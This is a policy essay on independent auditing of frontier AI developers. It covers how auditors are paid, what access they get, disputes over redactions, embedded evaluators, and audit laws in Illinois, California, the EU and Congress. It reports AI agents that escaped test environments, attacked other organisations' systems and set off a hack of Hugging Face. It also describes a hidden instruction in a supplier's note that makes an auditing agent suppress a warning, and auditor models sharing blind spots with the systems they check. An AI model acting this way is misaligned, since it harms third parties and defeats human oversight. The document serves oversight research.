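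| Source of money | Who would normally choose the auditor | Who could withdraw the money |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | The developer | The developer, by not renewing |
| Levy on developers | A public body | The legislature, or whoever approves the budget |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund's managers | Any contributor for its own share, or all of them together |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator picks its subjects, if developers agree | The donors |
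| Public budget | A ministry or agency | The government or legislature |

An evaluator can combine several of these sources so that losing any one funder would not force it to close. METR, for example, receives donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But it gets access to unreleased models from developers, and none of its funders could replace that access.

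## What the auditor may see and publish

An AI company can put pressure on an evaluator it has never paid, even without making a threat, because the company decides whether the evaluator sees its next model. METR takes no fees from developers, but one of its employees, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reported.

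### What a damaging finding can cost

Suppose an evaluator finds something damaging and values publishing it at F, which could include both the benefit to the public and the boost to its own reputation. If it publishes, there is a chance q that the developer never lets it back in. Each later audit would be worth V, and the evaluator values each one at a times the one before. All the later audits together are worth aV + a²V + a³V and so on, which adds up to aV/(1 − a). Publishing therefore pays only if:

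F > qaV / (1 − a)

With V at 1 and a at 0.8, the later audits are worth 4. If the chance of exclusion is 0.5, the evaluator gains by publishing the finding only if it is worth more than 2, the value of two whole audits. If the chance is 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.4. A legal right of access would lower the threshold by making exclusion less likely.

The law would have to protect the quality of access as well as the right to enter, because a developer can also retaliate by answering questions slowly or offering less informed staff. If the chance of exclusion is 0.1, but a developer that lets the evaluator back in makes each later audit a quarter less useful, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 1.3 and most of the benefit of the legal right disappears.

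Government evaluators can also lose access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. No statute gave the institute the power to require access.

Some evaluators also worry about other evaluators' access, a pressure they could feel even with no fear for their own future. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models went rogue and set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. They told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They had changed its structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but said that, apart from OpenAI's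 redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Levels of assurance and access

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company's risks as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4, which aren't yet feasible, go further in the same direction, and at AAL-4 an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art.

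They want auditors to have more access at higher levels. This can include a model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. They don't think a single visit is enough, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They would periodically review slow-moving matters such as safety culture in depth, add reviews after releases or serious incidents, and automate the monitoring of whatever changes fastest. A finding would lapse automatically once its assumptions stopped being true.

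Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) present a narrower scale, for access to test dangerous capabilities, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They consider model access, information about the model, and time separately, and combine the first two into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
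| AL1 | Send queries and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and lower-risk models |
| AL2 | See some internal data as well, such as activations | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | See all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The time evaluators get before release varies just as widely, from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short or shallow tests can miss a dangerous capability. They can also exaggerate one, because evaluators can't rerun a surprising result or learn enough to interpret it. A developer with a safe model therefore has its own reason to offer more access.

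An evaluator with AL3 access could learn a lot about what a model can do and still not know whether managers had ignored a warning about it. To find that out, the evaluator would need the company records and interviews that the higher assurance levels involve.

### Why developers keep things back

Developers fear that evaluators will pass trade secrets to rivals. Evaluators who work for several companies can do this unintentionally, by remembering how one company solved a problem. Even modest access can reveal a lot. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help an outsider work out the model's size and architecture.

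The Frontier Model Forum warns that details of safeguards could also help attackers evade them. Evaluators may need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, which would be valuable to a criminal.

Outside testing creates security risks. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during cyber evaluations by outsiders, with some safeguards turned down. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, while the security firm Irregular had intended its tests to be isolated. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one and probed METR's infrastructure in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

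These are good reasons to control who sees what, but they don't justify control over an evaluator's conclusions. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, confidentiality agreements and logs of which files each person opened. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team. Facts that are both secret and relevant are harder to handle. For example, how a company rewards a model in training could be valuable to a competitor and could also explain why the model deceives people.

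Two further measures under discussion in October 2026 would have restricted evaluators more directly. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that company employees might watch embedded teams as they worked, and that evaluators embedded at one company might be barred from working at another at the same time. Staff may be less frank with a colleague listening. An evaluator confined to one company would also lose more if excluded, because they would have no other work to fall back on.

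### The negotiations of autumn 2026

Amodei pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators and give them the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outside assessors employee-like access, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

Anthropic named its first partner, Accenture's Faculty, on 18 September, before settling the terms. Faculty would test models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledged there that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

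Despite their pledges, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in private negotiations as of 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How much that restricts an evaluator depends on what counts as confidential, and a company could apply the word to most of what an embedded evaluator learns.

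Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved a right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

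Anthropic's talks with METR ended on 15 October in an agreement close to Amodei's pledge. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They still could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic reported that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share it when an assessment really needs it. The embedded team also does not share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, which protects secrets without requiring METR to give up its other work.

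Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the main terms at both companies.

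| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
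| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, with selected models and tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader scope. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a supplier's than an auditor's.

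The blog thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and chooses which staff the team may interview. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the article's tone calls for some caution, but the restrictions appear in the announcements.

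OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week of the dismissal, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more. Balesni asked colleagues why, and none had a good answer. All three researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and believe those terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

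Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell outsiders. That would matter a great deal to Apollo, whose agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumour and misunderstanding, but it lets the company keep an employee's account out of the report when no document supports it. Apollo can at least state publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how this limits its conclusions. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

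### Who should judge a redaction

Redactions don't always weaken a report. Sato listed what METR had removed from its public evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of these changed METR's conclusions. For a 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR read five passages that the public couldn't see and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence, so readers know where they have to take its word.

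Readers learn little from being told only that a report contains redactions. Suppose the developer has blacked out a serious finding in one report in ten, and 60% of the other reports contain harmless redactions. A reader who sees a redaction should raise their estimate of the chance of a hidden serious finding from 10% to only about 16%. But if the evaluator can also comment on the redactions, and correctly tells harmful ones from harmless ones nine times out of ten, a complaint raises the chance to 63%, while acceptance lowers it to 2%.

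This makes the right to comment on redactions much more valuable than the right to disclose that they exist. It also helps an honest developer, because readers have less reason to suspect its harmless redactions. But an evaluator that fears exclusion may hesitate to complain, just as it may hesitate to publish.

A referee who didn't need future access could settle such disputes without facing that pressure. The two sides might agree in advance on a retired judge with a technical adviser. The evaluator would submit the full text, the developer would mark the passages it wanted redacted and give a reason for each, and the referee would allow only redactions that fit the agreed categories. If a passage was both secret and important, the referee could require a summary in its place. A fixed deadline would prevent the developer from delaying a report until after the model's release. If the developer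 paid the referee and chose a new one each time, the referee would have much the same incentives as the evaluator.

Redaction also needn't hide a finding from everyone. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Anyone who later sued or investigated the company could then ask what the board had known.

### When auditor and developer share tools

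An evaluator can be free to publish everything and still miss a fault because it relies on the developer's technology. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had so much material to read in six days that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers. If an evaluator's agents run on the same model as the system under review, they may also have the same blind spots.

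Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a protocol that scores this risk alongside the usual question of who controls the auditor. It gives each audit three scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI tools share with the system | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, safeguards and tools | The system itself |
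| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | The company running the system |
| 2 | A separate organisation hired by the company | At most a shared cloud service | Only someone who faked the record before signing it |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays it, with enforceable access | No shared AI components | Only someone who compromised the secure hardware that produced it |

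The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weakness, whether that means influencing the auditor, exploiting a blind spot the auditor shares with the system, or altering the evidence.

The middle column follows from the mathematics of shared mistakes. Suppose a system and its auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both miss it is:

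p² + ρp(1 − p)

When p is 0.1, both miss the fault 1% of the time if their errors are unrelated. If their errors always coincide, both miss it 10% of the time and the auditor adds nothing. Extra auditors with the same weakness help little. A group of n auditors is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so when ρ is 0.5, even a very large group is worth no more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Buying tools from different suppliers therefore helps less than one might expect.

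They apply the protocol to an AI agent that checks a company's purchases. In one case, a hidden instruction in a supplier's note causes the agent to suppress a warning. In another, an operator alters the log afterwards. The table shows the chance that different audits would expose each fault after the agent missed it.

| Audit | Scores | Grade | Hidden instruction | Altered log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
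| Internal team, same model family, company's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, signed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 90% |
| Outside firm, separate tools, secure hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 90% |
| The same, but appointed by a regulator | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% | 100% |

Replacing the internal team with an outside firm barely improves the chance of catching the hidden instruction if the firm uses the same model family. These figures come from Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumptions, not from measurements. One assumption is that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses share a cause with the system's, and the real share could be much lower. Taking the lowest score is also harsh, because it gives the second audit a grade of 0 even though that audit would usually catch an altered log.

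A trustworthy record can still be incomplete. METR and Redwood received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit to OpenAI, after they had pointed out gaps. Even perfect protection against tampering wouldn't have supplied the missing transcripts. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out, separately from the grade.

Access and independence can conflict under this protocol. An embedded evaluator who works on company computers and uses the company's model to search the company's logs may see far more than any visitor. Yet that audit could score 2 for control, 0 for shared tools and 1 for evidence, for a grade of 0. The evaluator could improve the grade by checking the most important findings by hand or with their own simple programs, since neither method uses the developer's model.

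### Does embedding give the public more information?

Embedded evaluators can observe a model during development, talk to the people who train it and check whether the company does what it promised. They also have more to lose if the company excludes them, because their access is worth more. The inequality can show which effect is larger.

Suppose a visiting team would find 30% of serious faults and an embedded team would find 70%. Each later audit is worth 1 to the visiting team and 2 to the embedded team, and a is still 0.8. The value of publishing a finding is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5, and each team publishes only when it gains from publishing.

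| Chance of exclusion (q) | Faults that visitors find and publish | Faults that embedded evaluators find and publish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 59% |

If publishing carries an even chance of exclusion, the embedded team finds more than twice as many faults as the other team but publishes fewer. It still publishes the most important ones, so the total value of what each team publishes is the same. If exclusion is unlikely, embedding is much better. These figures are invented, and they leave out faults that a developer fixes after a private warning. Counting those faults would favour embedding.

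Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison supports embedding, but a regulator places those examiners, and a bank can't remove them over an unwelcome report. METR's only protections at Anthropic are its agreement and the bad publicity the company would get for ending it. The threat of bad publicity may be quite effective while many people are watching, but less so for a little-known evaluator in the first tier.

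Several of the 2026 arrangements may also lead to wider access later. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after its current review. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their six-week assessment with one of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about release decisions. Starting small is sensible when neither side has done this before, but it makes future audits worth more than the present one, so the auditor has more to lose by reporting a damaging finding in the first report. The companies could reduce that pressure by agreeing on the conditions for wider access before the evaluators start, and basing them on factors such as security and competence rather than the first report's conclusions.

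## What laws and agreements now fix and leave open

An evaluator whose access depends on a contract can lose that access when the contract ends. A law can force a developer to accept an auditor every year, or let a government send its own. By December 2026 Illinois had the only American law that required independent audits of frontier developers, California had laws on who may carry out AI audits, and the European Commission could demand access to a model. Six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and members of Congress had put forward three bills. These arrangements differ mainly in who chooses the auditor, who reads the full report and what anyone can do in response to the report.

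### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it largely follows the frontier AI laws of California and New York but adds an audit requirement, which neither of those has. From January 2028, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year.

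The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, sets two conditions for an auditor's independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also be competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with expertise in frontier safety. Owning shares in the developer would clearly break the independence rule, but it is less clear whether a separate business deal would, such as Accenture's arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools. The text doesn't require rotation, restrict later jobs or stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked.

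The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following its own published safety framework. The framework must cover subjects such as dangerous capabilities and the risks of internal use, but the developer sets the thresholds. Vaguer commitments would make the audit easier to pass.

Auditors have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require them to read documents on its premises and can forbid notes or copies. An auditor who wanted to run new tests on a model might have to argue that access to the model counts as "materials".

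The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, but the auditor has no stated right to comment on the redactions. State officials also get the redacted copy. A separate clause exempts unredacted reports from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to hold some. However, the audit provisions don't require developers to provide them.

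The Act gives no one the power to block a model, but the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are small, but they mean an audit finding can lead to binding action, which is not true of most voluntary evaluations.

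In Illinois, the duty to have an audit has much more protection than the individual auditor. The duty is fairly durable, because a new governor couldn't remove it without legislation. Large developers also pay the state's costs of running the scheme, which gives the state less reason to cut its budget. If a federal law or guidance document required equivalent audits and incident reports, developers could comply with that instead. If the federal rules later became weaker, the state would have to update its guidance, and the Illinois duty would apply again.

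There is little scope for overreach because the auditor can only report, and only the attorney general can seek penalties over the audit or the safety framework. The state's emergency management agency can itself fine large developers $1,000 a day, but only for failing to file or correct a statement of who they are and who owns them. Outside the audit, the information gap narrows because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers write these summaries themselves and can choose a reasonable schedule, but they face a penalty for materially false statements.

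### California's rules for auditors

California took almost the opposite approach in two laws signed on 9 September 2026, which regulate auditors in more detail than Illinois does but do not require developers to hire one.

The first law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't review their own work or take on a client if another interest would likely impair their judgement. They also can't assign to an audit anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role in the audited work as the client's employee.

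Legislators weakened one of these protections, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so someone could sign a clean report and join the company days later. De Chiara and Schwarz's model suggests that a company could use such jobs to reward leniency without offering a bribe.

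The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors qualify. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept market rates from the company it assesses, but the company can't control its conclusions or tie payment to the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. An IVO that hid a fault to please one client could therefore lose the status it relies on to serve all its clients as an IVO.

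Neither law gives auditors a right of access or requires anyone to publish the results. The report goes to the audited company. AB 1405 does require the report to describe any serious gaps in the evidence or the auditor's access, which would help outsiders if they saw it.

SB 813 gives developers one reason to buy an audit. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that someone audited the system to an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and a developer faces a 2% chance each year of a $200 million lawsuit. If evidence of the audit reduces the developer's chance of losing by 10 percentage points, the expected saving is $400,000, which doesn't justify the audit on its own. A 30-point reduction would save $1.2 million, enough to cover the cost of the audit. The clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, so a developer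 also has reason to look for an undemanding auditor.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 before it passed. It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside checks before creating a class of official auditors. It also complained that applicants needed no minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent validation of their methods. The second complaint is fair, although the agency can still set stricter criteria. The alliance also wanted a guarantee that going without an audit couldn't be used to prove negligence. That would have helped keep the scheme voluntary, but removed some of the pressure to take part.

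An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety and had the state write minimum and advanced safety standards. Amendments on 24 August removed both, a late change that the alliance welcomed. An agency that answers to the governor now chooses auditors, so a new governor can change how strictly it chooses them.

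Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry. These are eight and 13 months earlier than the statutory deadlines of January 2028 and January 2029. Both new deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office. If his successor, Xavier Becerra, withdrew the order, the statutory deadlines would still apply.

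### What Newsom's experts recommended

The order also called for proposals for stronger laws, including outside auditors based in developers' offices and a way to shut models down in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that two years earlier Newsom had vetoed a bill with some of these measures. He changed his position after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems.

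The resulting report, released on 18 November, came from state agencies and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Under its proposals, independent testing would be compulsory during training, development and deployment. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn these into tests. CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise.

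The report also suggests that California consider having the state assign auditors to companies. Assignment was part of the successful Gujarat reform. It would be a larger change than licensing, because a licensed auditor still has to please the client that hires it. Legislators could easily drop the idea, since the experts only asked the state to consider it.

Developers would still pay for their audits, and the report proposes adding a surcharge to the fees. The surcharge would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud for AI, not to the auditors. This is an odd way to raise money while audits are voluntary, because it makes them more expensive. If audits became compulsory, the surcharge would work much like a small levy on developers.

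Auditors would get enough access to test the models and would give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would fix the weakest part of the Illinois arrangement, because officials could see what a developer wanted to keep from the public and judge whether it mattered. The experts also propose extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and requiring companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

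The most powerful proposal would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control of a model. The developer could then ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that dealt with the danger, such as cutting off the model's internet access if that was enough, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would have to investigate afterwards.

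These limits address most of the ways such a power could go wrong by accident. The requirement for strong evidence matters because, if a mistaken halt cost a developer $20 million a day and a court took five days to lift it, the developer would lose $100 million. The limits would do less against a governor who privately threatened a shutdown to get a favour. Officials would give the order, but independent auditors would produce much of the evidence. This would help, because an official with a political motive would have to persuade the auditors to support the order or act without their support.

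None of this is law. Becerra promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", and Anthropic welcomed the report in general terms. The report covers only catastrophic risks, so it leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. Its co-authors argue that a body of credentialed auditors would make those harms easier to examine later. They may well be right, but an oversight body's mandate also tends to widen this way.

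### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page document on the risks of frontier AI. According to the National Law Review, it calls for four layers at each company: controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems.

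The accord has no legal force, no penalties and no agency to supervise it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves nearly every decision to the company. It doesn't define an independent auditor, specify what the auditor may see or require anyone to publish the report. The board committee is the only part of the arrangement that could overrule managers, and the accord doesn't specify what the committee should do about a serious finding.

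As a result, the accord is much less durable than a statute. A new president or chief executive can ignore it. If each of the six companies had a 10% chance each year of quietly dropping its commitment, the chance that all six would still be keeping it after three years would be only about 15%. Companies may also find it harder to justify the expense once a rival stops paying it. A company can't opt out of a statute in this way, although a government can stop enforcing one.

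The accord does have advantages. The companies agreed to meet regularly to improve their standards, which they can do without waiting for a legislature. They can also learn which audits are useful before audits become compulsory. The accord says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. The National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests would stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, which fits what Callander and Krehbiel's model implies about fixed statutes.

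Even a voluntary scheme can overreach, because governments can put pressure on companies without a law. Ball, who now works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, gave an example in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a supposedly voluntary programme for testing frontier models. According to Ball, it quickly became a licensing system in practice. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be limited to a few American companies at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

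Ball's employer had an obvious interest in the matter, but the problem he describes is real. A licensing statute at least has to specify who decides, and can set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Informal pressure comes with none of these, so a developer has nothing to challenge in court.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them. Companies that sign a code of practice published in July 2025 also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons.

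A developer can skip the code's outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. A search could plausibly fail because the field is so small, but a developer could also make failure more likely by offering poor terms. The developer chooses and pays the evaluator. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined when it appeared. Companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act.

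The other route is an evaluation by the European Commission, which doesn't depend on the developer's choice. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to settle whether the developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint experts to do the evaluation, who must be independent of AI developers.

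The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, far more than the Illinois maximum.

The AI Office, which uses these powers, has very little formal independence. It is part of the Commission's civil service, with no separate legal personality, no board with fixed terms and no protected budget, and the Commission takes the binding decisions. EU treaties protect the Commission from instructions by national governments, so the office is well insulated from any single country's politics but not from the commissioners. A Commission that wanted good relations with American technology companies or the American government could open fewer investigations.

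The Act is harder to change than the AI Office's priorities. An amendment normally needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The EU courts can review the Commission's decisions, which restrains overreach. A panel of independent scientific experts can alert the office to a systemic risk. The panel can't force an investigation, but officials who ignored an alert would have to worry about being blamed after an accident.

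The table compares the arrangements in force or under discussion outside Congress.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can remove it | Access | Who gets the findings | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Materials reasonably necessary | Public and state officials, after redaction | Nobody |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Developer; the state can end its official status | Whatever the developer agrees to | Developer | Nobody |
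| California recommendations | Possibly the state | Developer | The state, by revoking its licence | Enough to test the models | State regulators, unredacted | State officials, in an emergency |
| White House accord | Developer | Presumably the developer | Developer | Not specified | A committee of the developer's board | Nobody outside the developer |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Developer | Developer | Enough for a proper test | AI Office, through the developer's report | Commission |
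| EU evaluation by the Commission | Commission | Commission | Commission | Legal right, including source code | Commission | Commission |

### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act exists in more than one version. The 22 July 2026 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would rely on private, federally licensed IVOs. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* names its sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. An IVO would decide whether a company's safety measures were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This is a more demanding test than the one in Illinois, where the auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own plan.

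In September, OpenAI supported the bill's audits but not the bill as a whole. Joseph Miller of the campaign group PauseAI UK told CBS News that companies probably wouldn't take strong enough precautions unless governments made them.

By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the new version with two other proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so officials could adapt quickly to new dangers, but developers would have less warning of what might get a model blocked.

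Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would do the most to make developers produce evidence, because a company that didn't disclose its model's risks couldn't release it. It also carries the greatest risk of excessive caution, since Ball's account of the informal system suggests that officials without a clear standard would refuse approval by default. If the government published its approval criteria and gave reasons for refusals, a court or the public could at least see when officials were being too cautious.

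The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would resemble the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compared its own evaluators, but the company couldn't end their contract. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give developers a reason to prevent harm that evaluators hadn't noticed. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, a very broad power for a new body.

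Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, four months before the next presidential term. If the new president wanted to remove the evaluators, they would have almost no record to cite in their defense.

The bills give their regulators little protection from the president, because each puts its regulator in an ordinary government department. Even if Congress wanted to protect the head of a licensing body from dismissal, it could do little since *Trump v. Slaughter*. The bills would take evaluation out of the developer's control but leave it close to the government, so how well it worked would depend heavily on who was president.

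The bills' best protection against a hostile president may be that none of them would override stronger state laws. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a new administration disables a federal regulator and a 20% chance that Illinois repeals its audit requirement. If the two events are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 8%. The real chance would be higher, because the same companies would lobby against both and the same political mood could end both. But a developer that stopped one law would still have to deal with the other. Companies might reasonably complain about paying for two sets of checks, though the Illinois provision for equivalent federal rules partly addresses this.

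### Private auditors and government evaluators

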